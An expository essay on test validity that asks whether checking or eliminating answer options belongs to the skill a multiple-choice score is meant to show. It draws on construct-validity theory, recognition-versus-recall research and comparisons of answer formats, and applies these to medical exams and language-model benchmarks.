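# Whether checking answer options is a legitimate part of the skill a test measures

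## What a multiple-choice score is taken to show

Each question on a multiple-choice test comes with several possible answers, and the examinee marks one. The score is usually the number of correct answers. Schools, licensing boards and employers rely on such tests because scoring them takes no judgement and because many short questions fit into one sitting. Developers of language models, AI systems that answer in written text, use such tests to compare their systems for much the same reasons.

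A multiple-choice question lists the right answer among its options, so an examinee can get it right by checking the options, without ever coming up with an answer. Whether this fairly shows the skill the testers care about or inflates the score depends on what the score is supposed to mean. Test theory has terms for specifying that meaning.

### The parts of an item

Test writers call each question an item. An example is item (a): which of 1, 2, 4 and 6 is a root of x³ − 4x² − 11x + 30 = 0? (A root is a value of x that makes the left side zero.) The question is the stem and the four numbers are the options. The correct option, 2, is the key, and the other three are distractors. Medical tests often split the stem into a description of a patient, called the vignette, and a question about it, called the lead-in. The National Board of Medical Examiners, which develops exams for American medical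 students, gives the number of distractors as three to seven in its *Item-Writing Guide* (2021).

Distractors are wrong options meant to catch people who do not know the answer. ACVIM's *Question-Writing Guidelines* (2025), for an examination in veterinary medicine, calls for wrong options that "look correct to the less knowledgeable". Writers usually invent them from experience, but Shin, Guo and Gierl's *Multiple-Choice Item Distractor Development Using Topic Modeling Approaches* describes a systematic method of extracting misconceptions from students' written answers and building the wrong options from them. The better the distractors, the less the options help an examinee who does not know the answer; if those in item (a) were "a triangle" and "Tuesday", anyone could find the key.

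NBME divides multiple-choice items into two families. In a one-best-answer item, exactly one option is the key, and the examinee chooses from a set known to contain it. In a true-false item, anywhere from one to all of the options may be true, and the examinee marks every true one. This is close to verification, which means judging whether a given candidate is correct with no guarantee that it is. NBME has stopped using true-false items because examinees too often had to guess where the writer drew the line between true and false. A score on an NBME examination therefore reflects choices the examinee made knowing that the key was among the options.

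### Constructs and the meaning of a score

A construct is the ability or knowledge that a test score should reflect. The term goes back to the 1950s, and *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defined it as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". The paper added that a construct comes with statements that people who have the attribute will, in situation X, act in manner Y, with a stated probability. This form is useful because the tester has to name the situation. "Can solve cubic equations" might be a claim about someone with an equation and a blank sheet of paper, or about someone who is also given a few proposed solutions. A correct answer to item (a) supports the second claim more directly than the first.

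Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a multiple-choice spelling test that replaces dictation. The natural way to defend the replacement is to give both tests to the same people and correlate the scores. A high correlation shows that people who do well on one test tend to do well on the other, but not that recognizing a correct spelling and writing one are the same ability. On Cronbach and Meehl's account, one test can replace another without further inquiry only if the correlation is so high that neither has appreciable reliable variance of its own, meaning stable differences between people that the other test misses. Otherwise, the tester must either keep the two scores separate or investigate what accounts for them.

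Validity is a matter of how well a score supports the meaning placed on it. An old and still popular definition is that a valid test measures what it is supposed to measure. The American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) jointly publish the profession's official definition in the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014). Its chapter *Validity* instead defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of test scores for a proposed use, and calls the phrase "the validity of the test" incorrect. Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, had argued for the same view two decades earlier in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995). He held that validity belongs to the meaning of the scores, and that scores depend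 on the people who respond and on the setting as well as on the items.

A school might use one mathematics test to place students in a course, to award a diploma and to evaluate teachers. Each use rests on a different claim about what the scores mean, and *Validity* states that evidence for placement does not carry over to the other uses. The same is true of the spelling test. A newspaper might use it to hire a proofreader, who has to spot misspellings in print, or a court might use it to hire a stenographer, who has to spell words correctly on hearing them. The multiple-choice version is much closer to the proofreader's job. Anyone who puts an existing score to a new use has to justify the new interpretation.

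*Validity and Truth*, by Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh, rejects this way of speaking and argues that validity should again be a property of tests. On its definition, a test X is valid for measuring attribute Y if and only if the sentence "scores on test X measure attribute Y" is true. The paper argues that calling an interpretation valid is just calling it true, so the word "valid" adds nothing. That is a reasonable point about the word, but the dispute changes little for option checking. The definition still mentions an attribute, so a test full of items like (a) could be valid for measuring the ability to recognize roots and invalid for measuring the ability to solve cubics. On either view, someone has to say what the scores should measure before anyone can object to how an examinee earned them.

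### Measuring too much and measuring too little

Critics of a score can bring two charges against it, and checking the options can give grounds for either.

Construct-irrelevant variance means differences between examinees' scores that come from something other than the construct. One of the theories of measurement that Borsboom and colleagues compare gives the idea a sharp form. Suppose one ability, θ, lies behind the scores. The items measure θ and nothing else only if, among examinees with the same θ, no other characteristic s helps to predict who gets an item right:

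P(correct | θ, s) = P(correct | θ)

Let θ be skill at solving cubic equations and s the habit of trying out the options. Suppose two students are equally unable to solve a cubic without answer options. On a multiple-choice question, one substitutes the four numbers and gets the mark, while the other guesses wrong. Their scores then don't depend on θ alone, and part of the difference between them reflects s.

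Messick distinguishes irrelevant difficulty from irrelevant easiness. Hard prose in a science test is an example of the first, because it lowers the scores of poor readers. The second occurs when "extraneous clues in item or task formats" let some people answer correctly without the ability being tested. NBME has collected such clues. In one flawed item, the lead-in ends with "an" and only one of the five diagnoses, "asthma attack", begins with a vowel. In another, on the effects of the drug furosemide, three of the five options are that potassium in the urine rises, falls or stays the same. One of those three must be true, so an examinee who has never heard of furosemide can rule out the remaining two options.

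No one claims that noticing the stray "an" tests medical knowledge. Substituting the options in item (a) is harder to classify, because it is real mathematics and requires knowing what a root is. Messick concedes that what counts as irrelevant is "a tricky and contentious issue". In his example, skill in communicating mathematical ideas might contaminate a test of mathematical knowledge but be a proper part of "mathematical power", a broader construct that includes both. Reading skill can likewise contaminate a score that describes subject knowledge but be useful in one that predicts success in a job that involves reading.

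The second charge, construct underrepresentation, is that the test fails to sample an important part of the construct. The definition in *Validity* covers missing content, psychological processes that a test does not engage, and "ways of responding" that it does not elicit. If solving a cubic includes finding a root when nobody has suggested one, a test made up of items like (a) does not require that part of the skill.

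A test can underrepresent a construct without introducing irrelevant variance. Suppose every student in a class knows to substitute the answer options into the equation and does the arithmetic without error. Substitution then creates no differences between their scores, so it adds no irrelevant variance. But everyone gets full marks, and the teacher has learned nothing about who can solve a cubic. The reverse happens when a test covers the whole construct but clumsy wording gives away the answers to a few items.

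The remedies differ too. Rewriting the options removes clues but doesn't add a missing way of responding. That requires free response, in which the examinee writes the answer without seeing options. Test theory calls this constructed response, and NCME's *Assessment Glossary* includes under that term anything from a single number to an essay or a proof. But free response can introduce its own contamination. *Validity* lists "the writing skill needed to compose a response" among the possible irrelevant influences on a reading test.

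Both charges concern the response process, the steps by which an examinee arrives at an answer. *Validity* does not require test makers to check this process for every test. If they say a test assesses mathematical reasoning, they should find out whether examinees reason about the material or follow a standard procedure that works only on those items. Other constructs are "only concerned with whether the problem was solved correctly", so any method is acceptable. Whether substituting one method for another does harm therefore depends on what the testers claim the test measures.

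### Four ways to use the options

"Checking the options" covers several activities, and item (a) shows how they differ.

An examinee can answer the item by verifying one option. Substituting 2 into the equation gives 8 − 16 − 22 + 30 = 0, and since the item has only one correct answer, the examinee can stop there. The check would work equally well on a number a classmate suggested, because it doesn't use the other three options.

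Elimination means rejecting options as wrong and choosing among those left. An examinee who substitutes 1, 4 and 6 gets 16, −14 and 36, so none of them is a root and 2 must be the key, even though the examinee has never tried it. This reasoning works only because the key is guaranteed to be in the list. Partial elimination also helps. A whole-number root of this equation must divide 30, and 4 does not, so an examinee who knows only this can eliminate one option and raise the chance of guessing correctly from one in four to one in three. Eliminating two options raises it to one in two.

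Ranking means comparing options on a scale and choosing the top one. It suits questions that ask for the best or most likely answer. It does not work for item (a), because a number either is a root or is not. The result for 4 is closer to zero than the result for 6, but that does not make 4 more of a root.

Finally, the examinee can produce an answer first and then look for it. Someone who factors the equation into (x − 2)(x − 5)(x + 3) = 0 gets the roots 2, 5 and −3 and finds 2 in the list. Under NBME's "cover-the-options" rule, a test-taker should usually be able to answer from the stem alone, with the options covered. The rule applies to item writers, and examinees don't have to cover the options. Even someone who solves the problem first gets some help from the list, because a student who mistakenly arrives at 3 will not find it there and will know to start again.

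The answer sheet shows the same mark whichever method an examinee uses. Examinees can also mix methods within one item, for instance by eliminating the two worst options and ranking the rest.

### What four items demand

The difference between checking and production (giving an answer without seeing any options) varies greatly by subject.

Checking the options in item (a) takes arithmetic with signed numbers and an understanding of what a root is. The usual way to produce an answer by hand is to list the positive and negative whole numbers that divide 30, substitute them until one works, divide out the corresponding factor and solve the remaining quadratic. Both approaches involve substitution, but a solver without options has to know where candidates come from and starts with sixteen of them instead of four.

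Item (b), which requires no calculation, asks which of four cities is Australia's capital: Canberra, Melbourne, Perth or Sydney. An examinee must know that Canberra is the capital whether they produce the answer or verify it, but to produce it they must also recall the name unprompted instead of recognising it in the list. They can eliminate options using other knowledge. For example, someone who remembers only that the capital is not the country's largest city can cross out Sydney.

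Item (c) asks which of five diagnoses fits a patient description. In NBME's example, a 32-year-old man has grown steadily weaker in his arms and legs over four days, ten days after a respiratory infection. The weakness is the same on both sides, his reflexes are gone and his sensation is intact. The key is Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves. The distractors are not wholly wrong, and NBME ranks them from least to most likely as poliomyelitis, myasthenia gravis, acute disseminated encephalomyelitis and polymyositis. Because the lead-in asks for the *most* likely diagnosis, checking that one option fits is not quite enough, since another may fit better. The examinee has to check the findings against each named disease and rank the diseases by fit. To produce the diagnosis without options, the examinee must think of Guillain-Barré syndrome from the findings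 alone, and then still weigh it against whatever other diseases have come to mind.

In item (d), the examinee chooses which of two summaries is faithful to a document, which requires close reading. Confirming that a summary is faithful means comparing every statement in it with the source, but a single false statement is enough to reject it, and rejecting one option settles the item. An examinee asked to write a summary would instead have to decide what matters in the document, compress it and introduce no errors. Any document has many faithful summaries, so an examinee who wrote one first would almost certainly not find it among the options. Seeing both options also helps the examinee know where to look, because at least one summary must be wrong or misleading wherever the two disagree, and a reader who notices the disagreement can check that passage of the document.

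## Deciding whether checking belongs to the skill

### Writing down the claim

Whether checking options belongs to the skill depends on what the testers claim, so they first have to state the claim in full. Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, offers a way to do this by treating the interpretation of a score as an argument. The score is the premise, the conclusion is a decision or a statement about the examinee, and a chain of inferences connects the two. Kane calls this chain the interpretive argument. The testers' evidence and reasoning for believing it make up the validity argument.

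Testers should write the chain down before they collect any evidence. Otherwise, Kane warns, they tend to gather whatever is easiest to get and cannot tell how much progress they have made. Once the chain is written, they can look for its most doubtful step and study it.

Kane's example is a college that uses an algebra test to place new students in either calculus or a remedial algebra course. The college assumes that students need algebra to succeed in calculus. It also assumes that the test measures the algebra needed for calculus, reliably and without much systematic error, and that the cutoff score separates students who have enough algebra from those who don't. Other assumptions usually go unstated, such as that the remedial course teaches the missing algebra. In Kane's view, interpretive arguments fail more often because of faulty or hidden assumptions than because of bad logic.

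The inference in the chain that matters most for option checking is what Kane calls extrapolation, which is drawing conclusions about behaviour that differs from what the tester observed. The college sees a student answer separate multiple-choice items in one session and concludes that the student can use algebra in other settings. The soundness of that conclusion depends on how similar the processes that examinees use in the two situations are, or how much they overlap.

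Suppose the placement test includes item (a), the cubic equation with four answer options, and a student gets it right by substituting the options. A calculus student has to solve this kind of equation to find where certain curves peak, but without options to try. The college has therefore assumed, probably without saying so, that people who can pick out a root can also find one. That may be true of its students, but the college needs evidence for it.

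### Three questions

No single source gives a rule for option checking. Three questions follow, however, from combining Kane's account of extrapolation with Messick's idea of irrelevant clues and the difference between choosing and verification:

1. Does the target situation, meaning the situation outside the test that the score should tell us about, supply candidate answers?
2. Does the checking draw on the knowledge that the testers say they are measuring?
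3. Would the examinee's strategy still work if the list might contain no correct answer?

Asking whether a situation supplies candidate answers applies Kane's idea of overlapping processes to answer options. A proofreader is given candidates to check and a stenographer isn't, but many situations fall in between. A mechanic sometimes starts with the customer's theory of what is wrong with the car and sometimes with only a noise.

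The question about knowledge catches clues like the stray "an" before "asthma attack", which distort the score whatever the target situation looks like.

For the question about the guarantee, suppose item (a) had the options 1, 3, 4 and 6, none of which is a root (substituting 3 gives −12). A student who tests every number finds that none works, but a student who rejects 1, 4 and 6 and then chooses 3 without testing it is wrong. Both students would have received the mark on the real item.

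Some jobs consist of picking from a closed list, and a test of those jobs can fairly reward a strategy that depends on the guarantee that one option is correct. An editor with two proposed headlines and a minute left has to run one of them, so the better one is the right choice even if neither is good. But where a person may face a list with no correct option, marks earned by elimination overstate how well that person will do.

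Checking answer options distorts the score if it uses the wrong knowledge. If it uses the right knowledge and the target situation also supplies candidate answers, checking belongs to the skill, except for strategies that need a guarantee the target situation doesn't give. If it uses the right knowledge but the target situation supplies no candidate answers, the score supports a claim about judging answers. A claim about producing them needs separate evidence that people who judge answers well also produce them well.

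### One cubic, two verdicts

Suppose a teacher uses item (a) to show that students can factorise cubic equations. In the target situation, students have an equation and a blank sheet of paper, with no candidate answers to check. A student can substitute 2 without knowing how to find a factor or what to do with one. Substitution would still work if the list had no correct answer, but that doesn't justify the teacher's claim, because checking is not part of the skill the teacher has in mind and the item leaves out most of that skill.

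If the teacher uses the same item to show that students know what a root is, checking is what the teacher wants to see. The target situation might be a student who reads a number off a classmate's page or a calculator and has to tell whether it solves the equation. That student always has a candidate to test, and substituting it applies the definition of a root directly. Even elimination does little harm, because a student who shows that 1, 4 and 6 are not roots has applied the definition correctly three times before relying on the guarantee that one option is correct. Factorising is now the more doubtful method, because a student could factorise by rote, read 2 off the factor (x − 2) and not know that putting 2 into the equation makes the left side zero.

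A teacher might also want to find out where a student's procedure goes wrong. In *Open-Ended Versus Multiple-Choice Response Formats*, Birenbaum and Tatsuoka studied this use with a test on adding fractions. They gave it to 285 eighth-grade students, of whom 148 wrote their own answers and 137 chose from options. They compared the number of different error types and the misconceptions they could diagnose from the answers, and concluded that the format affects diagnosis. The same should be true of item (a), because a student who substitutes the options never carries out the procedure that the teacher wants to inspect.

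### The capital, the patient and the summaries

If the claim about item (b) is that a student knows Canberra is Australia's capital, recognising the name uses the right fact and works even without a guarantee that the correct answer is listed. A student who knows the fact would reject a list of Melbourne, Perth, Sydney and Adelaide. Crossing out Sydney because the capital is not the largest city uses a true and related fact, but the student still has to guess among the other three cities, and on a list without Canberra the guess would always be wrong. Recognition also requires a list of candidates, which a drop-down menu supplies but a conversation doesn't. So the verdict on this item depends mostly on whether people who recognise a name can also recall it.

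Item (c) lists five possible diagnoses for a patient with four days of growing weakness. A doctor wouldn't normally be given such a list, but may have candidates from a referral letter or a colleague, and there is evidence that clinicians rule out alternatives as part of their ordinary reasoning. Matching the findings to each disease also requires medical knowledge. The item therefore supports the claim that an examinee can weigh Guillain-Barré syndrome against similar diseases, but gives much weaker support to the claim that the examinee would have thought of it without the list.

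The guarantee matters more here than in the other items. If Guillain-Barré syndrome were removed from the list, polymyositis would be the most likely diagnosis left, according to NBME's ranking. An examinee who has learned to pick the best option listed would pick it. With a real patient, a good doctor would notice that nothing on the list fits well and keep looking, but the item gives no credit for that.

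Item (d), which presents two summaries of a document, suits a claim about judging summaries. If an organisation wants a language model to compare pairs of summaries and keep the more faithful one, the model will always choose between given summaries, as it does in the item, and close reading is the relevant ability. The item fits less well if the organisation wants the model to approve summaries one at a time before publication, because both summaries in a pair could then be unfaithful. A model that finds an error in one and accepts the other unread would let mistakes through. The item offers only indirect evidence that a model writes faithful summaries.

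### Choice as evidence of knowledge

Defenders of multiple choice rely mostly on the question about knowledge. Robert Ebel, who wrote the textbook *Essentials of Educational Measurement*, made the case in *Prospects for Evaluation of Learning*, a 1969 essay published in Panorama. Ebel held that schools spend most of their time helping students gain command of useful verbal knowledge, and that objective tests (tests that need no judgement to score) can measure much of it. He thought the supposed faults of these tests were not inherent in the format. He argued that writers with reasonable skill and care can make ambiguity harmless, and that objective questions look trivial more often than essay questions only because an essay test has room for few questions, so its writer tends to make each one broad.

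Ebel argued that motivated students seldom guess blindly on a test that suits them. The more relevant information they have, he reasoned, the more often their informed guesses are right, so these guesses "provide valid indications of achievement". *Improving Your Test Questions*, a University of Illinois guide for teachers that draws on Ebel's textbook, likewise says an objective item requires a store of knowledge, an ability to relate facts and principles, and "a coherent and logical choice among several alternatives".

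This is a good defence of partial elimination when the claim is broad. A student who can cross out Sydney has better odds on item (b) than one who knows nothing. Over a long test on Australia, the better-informed student will tend to score higher, as they should. The defence is weaker when the claim is about one fact or one procedure, because a student can then gain marks by knowing something else.

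Ebel also argued that guessing and ambiguity can't be serious problems in a test that gives reliable scores, because they would make scores inconsistent from one occasion to the next. This reasoning holds for lucky guesses but not for a consistent strategy. A student who always substitutes the options into the equation will get the same high score every time, and the test will look very reliable. This is why the college in Kane's placement example has to assume both that its test is reliable and that no systematic error affects the scores.

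Ebel's point that the format is not to blame holds up better. An item writer who wants to test factorising can ask for the difference between the largest and smallest roots of the cubic. The answer is 8, but substituting 8 into the equation doesn't help, so the student has to find the roots −3, 2 and 5 before choosing an option.

Frederiksen (1981), in *The Real Test Bias*, a report for the Educational Testing Service, argued that when governments hold schools accountable for scores on multiple-choice tests, schools work to raise those scores and neglect skills that the tests don't measure. Frederiksen granted that format makes little difference in tests of basic skills, but argued that it does make a difference in complex tasks that involve problem solving. The usual formats therefore favour teaching crystallised intelligence (roughly, the use of acquired knowledge) over fluid intelligence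 (the ability to deal with unfamiliar problems).

Although they reached different conclusions, Ebel and Frederiksen both accepted that teachers and students direct their work toward the test. Ebel thought this would do more good than harm as long as the tests were good and were not the only basis for evaluation. Twelve years later, Frederiksen reported that cheap multiple-choice tests had "virtually driven out" free-response tests. If so, one of Ebel's conditions no longer held.

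Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, separates support for what a score means from support for a particular use of it, and that distinction helps here. A test full of items like (a) might measure knowledge of roots well and still be a bad way to judge schools, because it gives them no reason to teach factorising. Use can also change what a score means. Suppose that at first only students who can factorise think of substituting the options. Once teachers drill everyone in substitution, the same score is only weak evidence that a student can factorise.

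Hutson, Schmauder and colleagues (2026) take a position between the two camps in *Framework for Use of Multiple-Choice Questions*. They argue that multiple-choice questions are neither valid nor invalid in themselves, and that their value depends on the claim being made and the design of the questions. They also note that checking is itself an educational goal. The revised Bloom's taxonomy, a widely used classification of what students should learn to do, includes a level called evaluating, which means making judgements by checking and critiquing against standards. A teacher with that goal should want students to check things. A test of checking does not measure the next level up, creating.

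### The argument from how people use language models

Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025) apply these ideas to AI most directly, in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* They argue that multiple-choice questions test validation, meaning the ability to judge answers that someone else has supplied. This suits a model that has to grade other models' answers or rank candidate answers, but not one that has to produce its own, as in writing or coding. They cite work in which skill at choosing answers did not match skill at producing them, so a defender of the format cannot simply assume that a model that picks good answers will also write good ones.

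Balepur and colleagues also argue that tests should resemble what people ask models to do, because many leaderboards, which rank models by their test scores, exist to help people choose a model. They found that multiple choice made up 32% of the tasks in HELM (a large collection of benchmarks), 71% of those in OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and 79% of those in the OpenLLM leaderboard. By contrast, drawing on a 2023 analysis of conversations that ChatGPT users had shared publicly, they estimate that at most 7.2% of requests asked for validation (4.3% for an evaluation of something and 2.9% for a comparison).

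People use language models for much more in 2026 than they did in 2023, so the estimate needs checking against newer data. Anthropic (2026) sampled a million conversations with its Claude models from one week in February and sorted them into five types of interaction, including validation. In the Claude app, validation had grown slightly since November. Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026), a summary of the findings, puts validation's share at 5.6% among people who had signed up at least six months earlier and 4.4% among newer users. The categories differ from those of 2023, so these figures don't show a trend, but they suggest that requests for checking are still rare.

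Other data suggest that checking and producing are harder to separate. According to the United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, in about two-thirds of writing requests, users ask ChatGPT to modify text they supply, for example by editing, critiquing or translating it. A user who asks for an edit does supply a candidate, as a multiple-choice item does, but to improve the text the model has to find what is wrong with it and then write something better. A multiple-choice item tests at most the first step.

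The usual multiple-choice benchmark guarantees that one of the options is correct, and in that respect it matches even less of what users want than the 7.2% that Balepur and colleagues claim. A user who asks whether an essay is any good supplies one candidate with no guarantee that it is good, so the request is for verification. Only the 2.9% who asked for a comparison wanted something close to choosing, and even they may have offered two bad options.

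Their argument has limits. They recommend multiple choice for work like that of a developer who has a model grade thousands of answers automatically, but conversations that people choose to share don't include that work. Frequency is also a poor guide to importance. People rarely ask a model to check a drug dose, but they have good reason to care how well it does so.

The argument from use is a strong objection to telling people that the model with the best multiple-choice score will serve them best, but it has little bearing on whether a researcher can use the same score to find out if a model knows organic chemistry. Balepur and colleagues object to that use on the separate grounds that multiple-choice items mostly test recalling, understanding and applying knowledge, and that good items for analysing or evaluating are hard to write. They advise defining the ability first and choosing the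 format afterwards, which is close to Kane's advice. Under that approach, usage statistics matter only when the ability being tested is usefulness to the people who produced the statistics.

### Production as proposing and checking

One reply to all these criticisms is that producing an answer already involves checking. People often solve a problem by proposing a candidate answer, testing it, and trying another if it fails, a method known as generate-and-test. Kane mentions one example, Karl Popper's account of science as conjecture followed by attempted refutation. If people produce answers this way, a multiple-choice item tests a real part of production, and the options remove only the need to propose candidates.

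The reply is strongest for item (a). A solver without options might try 1, then −1, then 2 from the sixteen candidates, and 2 works. An examinee with options tries 1 and then 2. The options save the examinee one substitution and the need to know where candidates come from. That loss is modest if the claim is only that a student can find a root of this equation.

Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) suggests that much larger tasks also involve choosing. It describes making apps, games and presentations as requiring "selection among many possible choices", and finds that users leave more decisions to Claude in such work than in calculations or translations. A model that builds a website has to compare layouts many times. Usage studies that count requests would record this work as production, so they understate how much judging it involves.

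But these are choices among possibilities that the model has to come up with itself, and that ability can vary from one examinee to the next. A simple model makes the consequence visible. Let p be the chance that the right answer is among the candidates a person thinks of, and v the chance that the person picks it out once it is there. Then

P(correct without options) = p × v

P(correct with options) = v

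The model assumes that picking out the right answer is equally hard with and without options, which is not quite true, because a test writer's distractors may be more or less tempting than a person's own mistakes. Suppose Ana has p = 0.9 and v = 0.8, while Ben has p = 0.4 and v = 0.9. Without options, Ana gets 72% of the answers right and Ben 36%. With options, Ana gets 80% and Ben 90%. The multiple-choice test therefore ranks Ben above Ana, although she is better at producing answers and the test measures a real part of that skill.

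If everyone thinks of the right candidate almost every time, p is close to 1 and the tester loses little by supplying the options. That may be so for the sixteen divisors of 30, which any student can list after a lesson on the method. It is less likely for item (c), where the hard part may be thinking of Guillain-Barré syndrome at all. For item (d), a writer works out most of the summary from the document and checks the draft as it grows. Nobody writes a summary by testing strings of words until one is faithful, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10²⁰⁰ different strings of fifty words, nearly all of them nonsense.

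People don't always produce an answer by proposing candidates and checking them. Most people who know Australia's capital remember it. A student who has found the root 2 of the cubic can get the other two roots from the quadratic formula without trying candidates. Item (a) doesn't require that stage, so if the item is meant to support a claim about factorising, its options remove more than the need to propose candidates.

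The reply therefore answers the objection that checking plays no part in producing an answer. It doesn't show that a person who checks well can also produce answers, since that depends on how much p differs among the people or models that the testers want to compare. A tester who relies on the reply adds to the interpretive argument the assumption that these differences are small, and needs evidence for it as for any other assumption.

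## Whether recognising and producing answers are different abilities in people

A college that uses multiple-choice scores to judge how well students can produce answers assumes that students who choose well also produce well. Psychologists have studied a simple version of this assumption in the laboratory by comparing what people recognise with what they recall. Testers have studied it more directly by giving the same questions with and without answer options.

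### Recognition and recall

In a typical memory experiment, people study a list of words and take a test on it later. In a recall test, they write down the words they remember. In a recognition test, they see a mixture of studied and new words and pick out the ones they studied. People usually recognise many words they can't recall.

An early explanation was that recall is a generate-and-test process. The person searches memory for candidate words and then checks whether each one was on the list. A recognition test supplies the candidates, so the person only has to check them. This explanation implies that anyone who can recall a word can also recognise it, because recognition is one of the steps in recall.

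In 1973 the psychologists Endel Tulving and Donald Thomson showed that people sometimes fail to recognise words they can recall. Their participants studied words paired with weakly related cues, such as "cold" with "ground". Later the experimenters gave them a strongly related word, such as "hot", and asked what words came to mind. Many wrote "cold". When asked which of the words they had written came from the list, participants picked out only about a quarter of those that did. Yet when they saw "ground" and the other original cues again, they recalled nearly two-thirds of the studied words. Tulving and Thomson proposed that a cue works only if it matches the way the person stored the memory. Someone who learned "cold" as a property of the ground may not connect it with the "cold" that is the opposite of "hot". Without such a mismatch, recognition is nearly always easier than recall.

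Dual-process accounts hold that people recognise things in two ways. Familiarity is a quick feeling of having met something before, without details, while recollection brings back details of the earlier meeting. The psychologist George Mandler described seeing a man on a bus, being sure that you know him, and only later working out that he is the butcher from the supermarket. Familiarity can be enough to recognise a word, but recall depends mostly on recollection, so a person who has only the feeling of familiarity can pass a recognition test but fail a recall test.

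Other psychologists think that both tests depend on a single quantity, the strength of the memory, and that recognition requires less of it. The simplest version of this view is hard to reconcile with the well-established finding that people recall common words better than rare ones but recognise rare words better than common ones. If recognition were only an easier form of recall, people should do better with the same words on both tests.

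Not all of this carries over to exams, because students there judge whether an answer is correct, not whether a word was on a list, as people do in the laboratory. A student who can't recall the name of Australia's capital may see "Canberra" among the options in item (b) and remember a lesson about it. But familiarity alone is a poor guide, because good distractors are as familiar as the key. In this item, most people outside Australia have heard of Sydney far more often than Canberra.

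Hift (2014), in *Should essays and other "open-ended"-type questions retain a place ...?*, describes an exam question about a patient with nosebleeds, a rash and a very low platelet count. Examinees must choose the most urgent of five treatments, all of which doctors use for patients with similar symptoms. Hift argues that nobody could recognise the answer without first analysing the case. That goes a little too far, since a student might rule out some of the treatments after a partial analysis, but the question clearly demands more than a feeling of familiarity. The laboratory work shows that recognition and recall can diverge, but finding out how far choosing and producing answers diverge on an exam requires comparisons of real tests.

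### Easier or different

Those comparisons address both whether examinees score higher when they see options and whether the options change what the score measures. People often confuse these two questions. An invented example shows that answering one doesn't settle the other.

Suppose Carla, Dan and Eve take a test without options and get 40%, 60% and 80% of the answers right. They then take an equivalent test with four options per item. On every item for which they can't produce the answer, they guess blindly and are right a quarter of the time. If P is the score without options, the expected score with options is

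P + (1 − P)/4

This gives Carla 55%, Dan 70% and Eve 85%. Everyone scores higher and the gaps between them shrink from 20 points to 15, but the order is the same. The tester could recover the original scores by subtracting 25 and dividing by 0.75, so the options have made the test easier without changing what it measures.

Now suppose that Carla checks the options instead of guessing and reaches 80%, while Dan and Eve go on guessing.

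| | Without options | With options, all guess blindly | With options, Carla checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 40% | 55% | 80% |
| Dan | 60% | 70% | 70% |
| Eve | 80% | 85% | 85% |

Carla now scores higher than Dan, although he can produce 50% more answers than she can. The correlation between scores with and without options falls from 1 to 0.33. Carla's option gain, the rise in her score beyond what blind guessing would add, is 25 points, and the other two have none. If the testers meant the score to reflect how well people produce answers, it is now doubtful that it does. But if they wanted to know who judges answers well, the test without options ranks Carla too low.

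Gains from seeing the options don't always change how people rank. If all three checked the options and got half of their missed items right, they would score 70%, 80% and 90%. Each would have gained more than guessing explains, but their ranking would stay the same. The ranking changes only when some people gain much more from the options than others with similar production scores.

Which of the two questions matters depends on how the score is used. An employer who hires the best ten applicants needs to rank them correctly and can ignore an equal rise in everyone's scores. A licensing board that reads 80% as "can name the diagnosis in four cases out of five" will be wrong even if the ranking is perfect.

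### How much easier the options make a test

Breuer, Scherndl and Ortner (2023), in *Effects of response format on achievement and aptitude assessment results*, combined 102 studies comparing open and closed questions. Scores were higher on closed questions, mostly multiple choice, by an average of 0.65 standard deviations. That would move a student from the middle of a class of 100 to about 26th place if scores followed a bell curve. The gap was 0.52 standard deviations when the two versions shared a stem and 0.88 when they didn't, so some of the difference across studies comes from comparing different questions. Guessing also accounts for some of it, since the gap was 1.51 for true-false questions, where a blind guess is right half the time, and 0.60 for questions with four or five options. Breuer and colleagues also found signs that studies with small or contrary results may have gone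 unpublished, which would make the average too high.

In *Very short answer questions vs. multiple choice questions in health professions education*, Sher, Arshad and colleagues (2026) could pool the scores of only six groups of students, from three studies, and at first found no significant difference between the two formats. They then dropped one study, in which students had scored higher without options and the investigators had marked the short answers by hand. In the remaining five groups, students scored 0.86 standard deviations higher on multiple choice. The direction agrees with the larger synthesis, but the result depends heavily on leaving out that one study.

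Sam and colleagues (2019), in *Comparing single-best-answer and very-short-answer questions*, tested 1,417 volunteers from 20 British medical schools who were preparing for their final exams. The students answered 50 questions in one to five words each, then immediately answered the same questions with five options. They scored 21 percentage points higher with the options. On average, 42.7% of the students who got a question wrong without options got it right with them, more than twice the 20% expected from blind guessing. Sam and colleagues concluded that multiple-choice questions can give a false impression of competence.

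The students in their study saw every question twice, always with the options second, so some may have improved simply by thinking about it again. In an earlier study, *Very-short-answer questions* (2018), Sam and colleagues randomly assigned 155 students to answer without options first and 144 to answer with options first. The gap was much smaller in the second group. But that order is also biased, because a student who has just seen the correct answer in a list can write it down a little later.

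*An experimental comparison of multiple-choice and short-answer questions* (Mee, Pandian and colleagues, 2023) avoided both problems. The researchers, most of whom work at NBME, took 100 multiple-choice items from the American medical licensing exam and made a second version of each by removing the options. Over a year, every student who took NBME's internal medicine exam received four of the items at random, two in each format, and no student saw the same item in both. The exam usually counted towards their grades, so they had reason to try. On the 71 items that the researchers could score fairly in both formats, students got 80% right with options and 65% without.

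Students missed 35% of the items without options, and providing options cut that by 15 percentage points, or 43%. Sam and colleagues found almost exactly the same rate. The match may be partly luck, because the figure from Mee and colleagues is a net one that includes items on which the options lowered scores.

Blind guessing explains very little of the 15 points. Blind guessers spread their answers evenly over the options, so each distractor should attract about as many of them as the correct answer does. In this experiment the least popular distractor attracted 1% of examinees on average, so lucky blind guesses can have added only about one point. Mee and colleagues infer that examinees mostly drew on partial knowledge.

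Some of the advantage of multiple choice comes from the options making the question clearer, rather than from students recognising the answer. With the options removed, three physicians judged 29 items too ambiguous to score, because a question such as "What is the best next step in diagnosis?" has many defensible answers. These items were set aside. Listing five laboratory tests as options makes it clear that the question is about laboratory tests. One of the items kept had the correct answer "No further testing is indicated", which few students would think of writing when asked for a next step.

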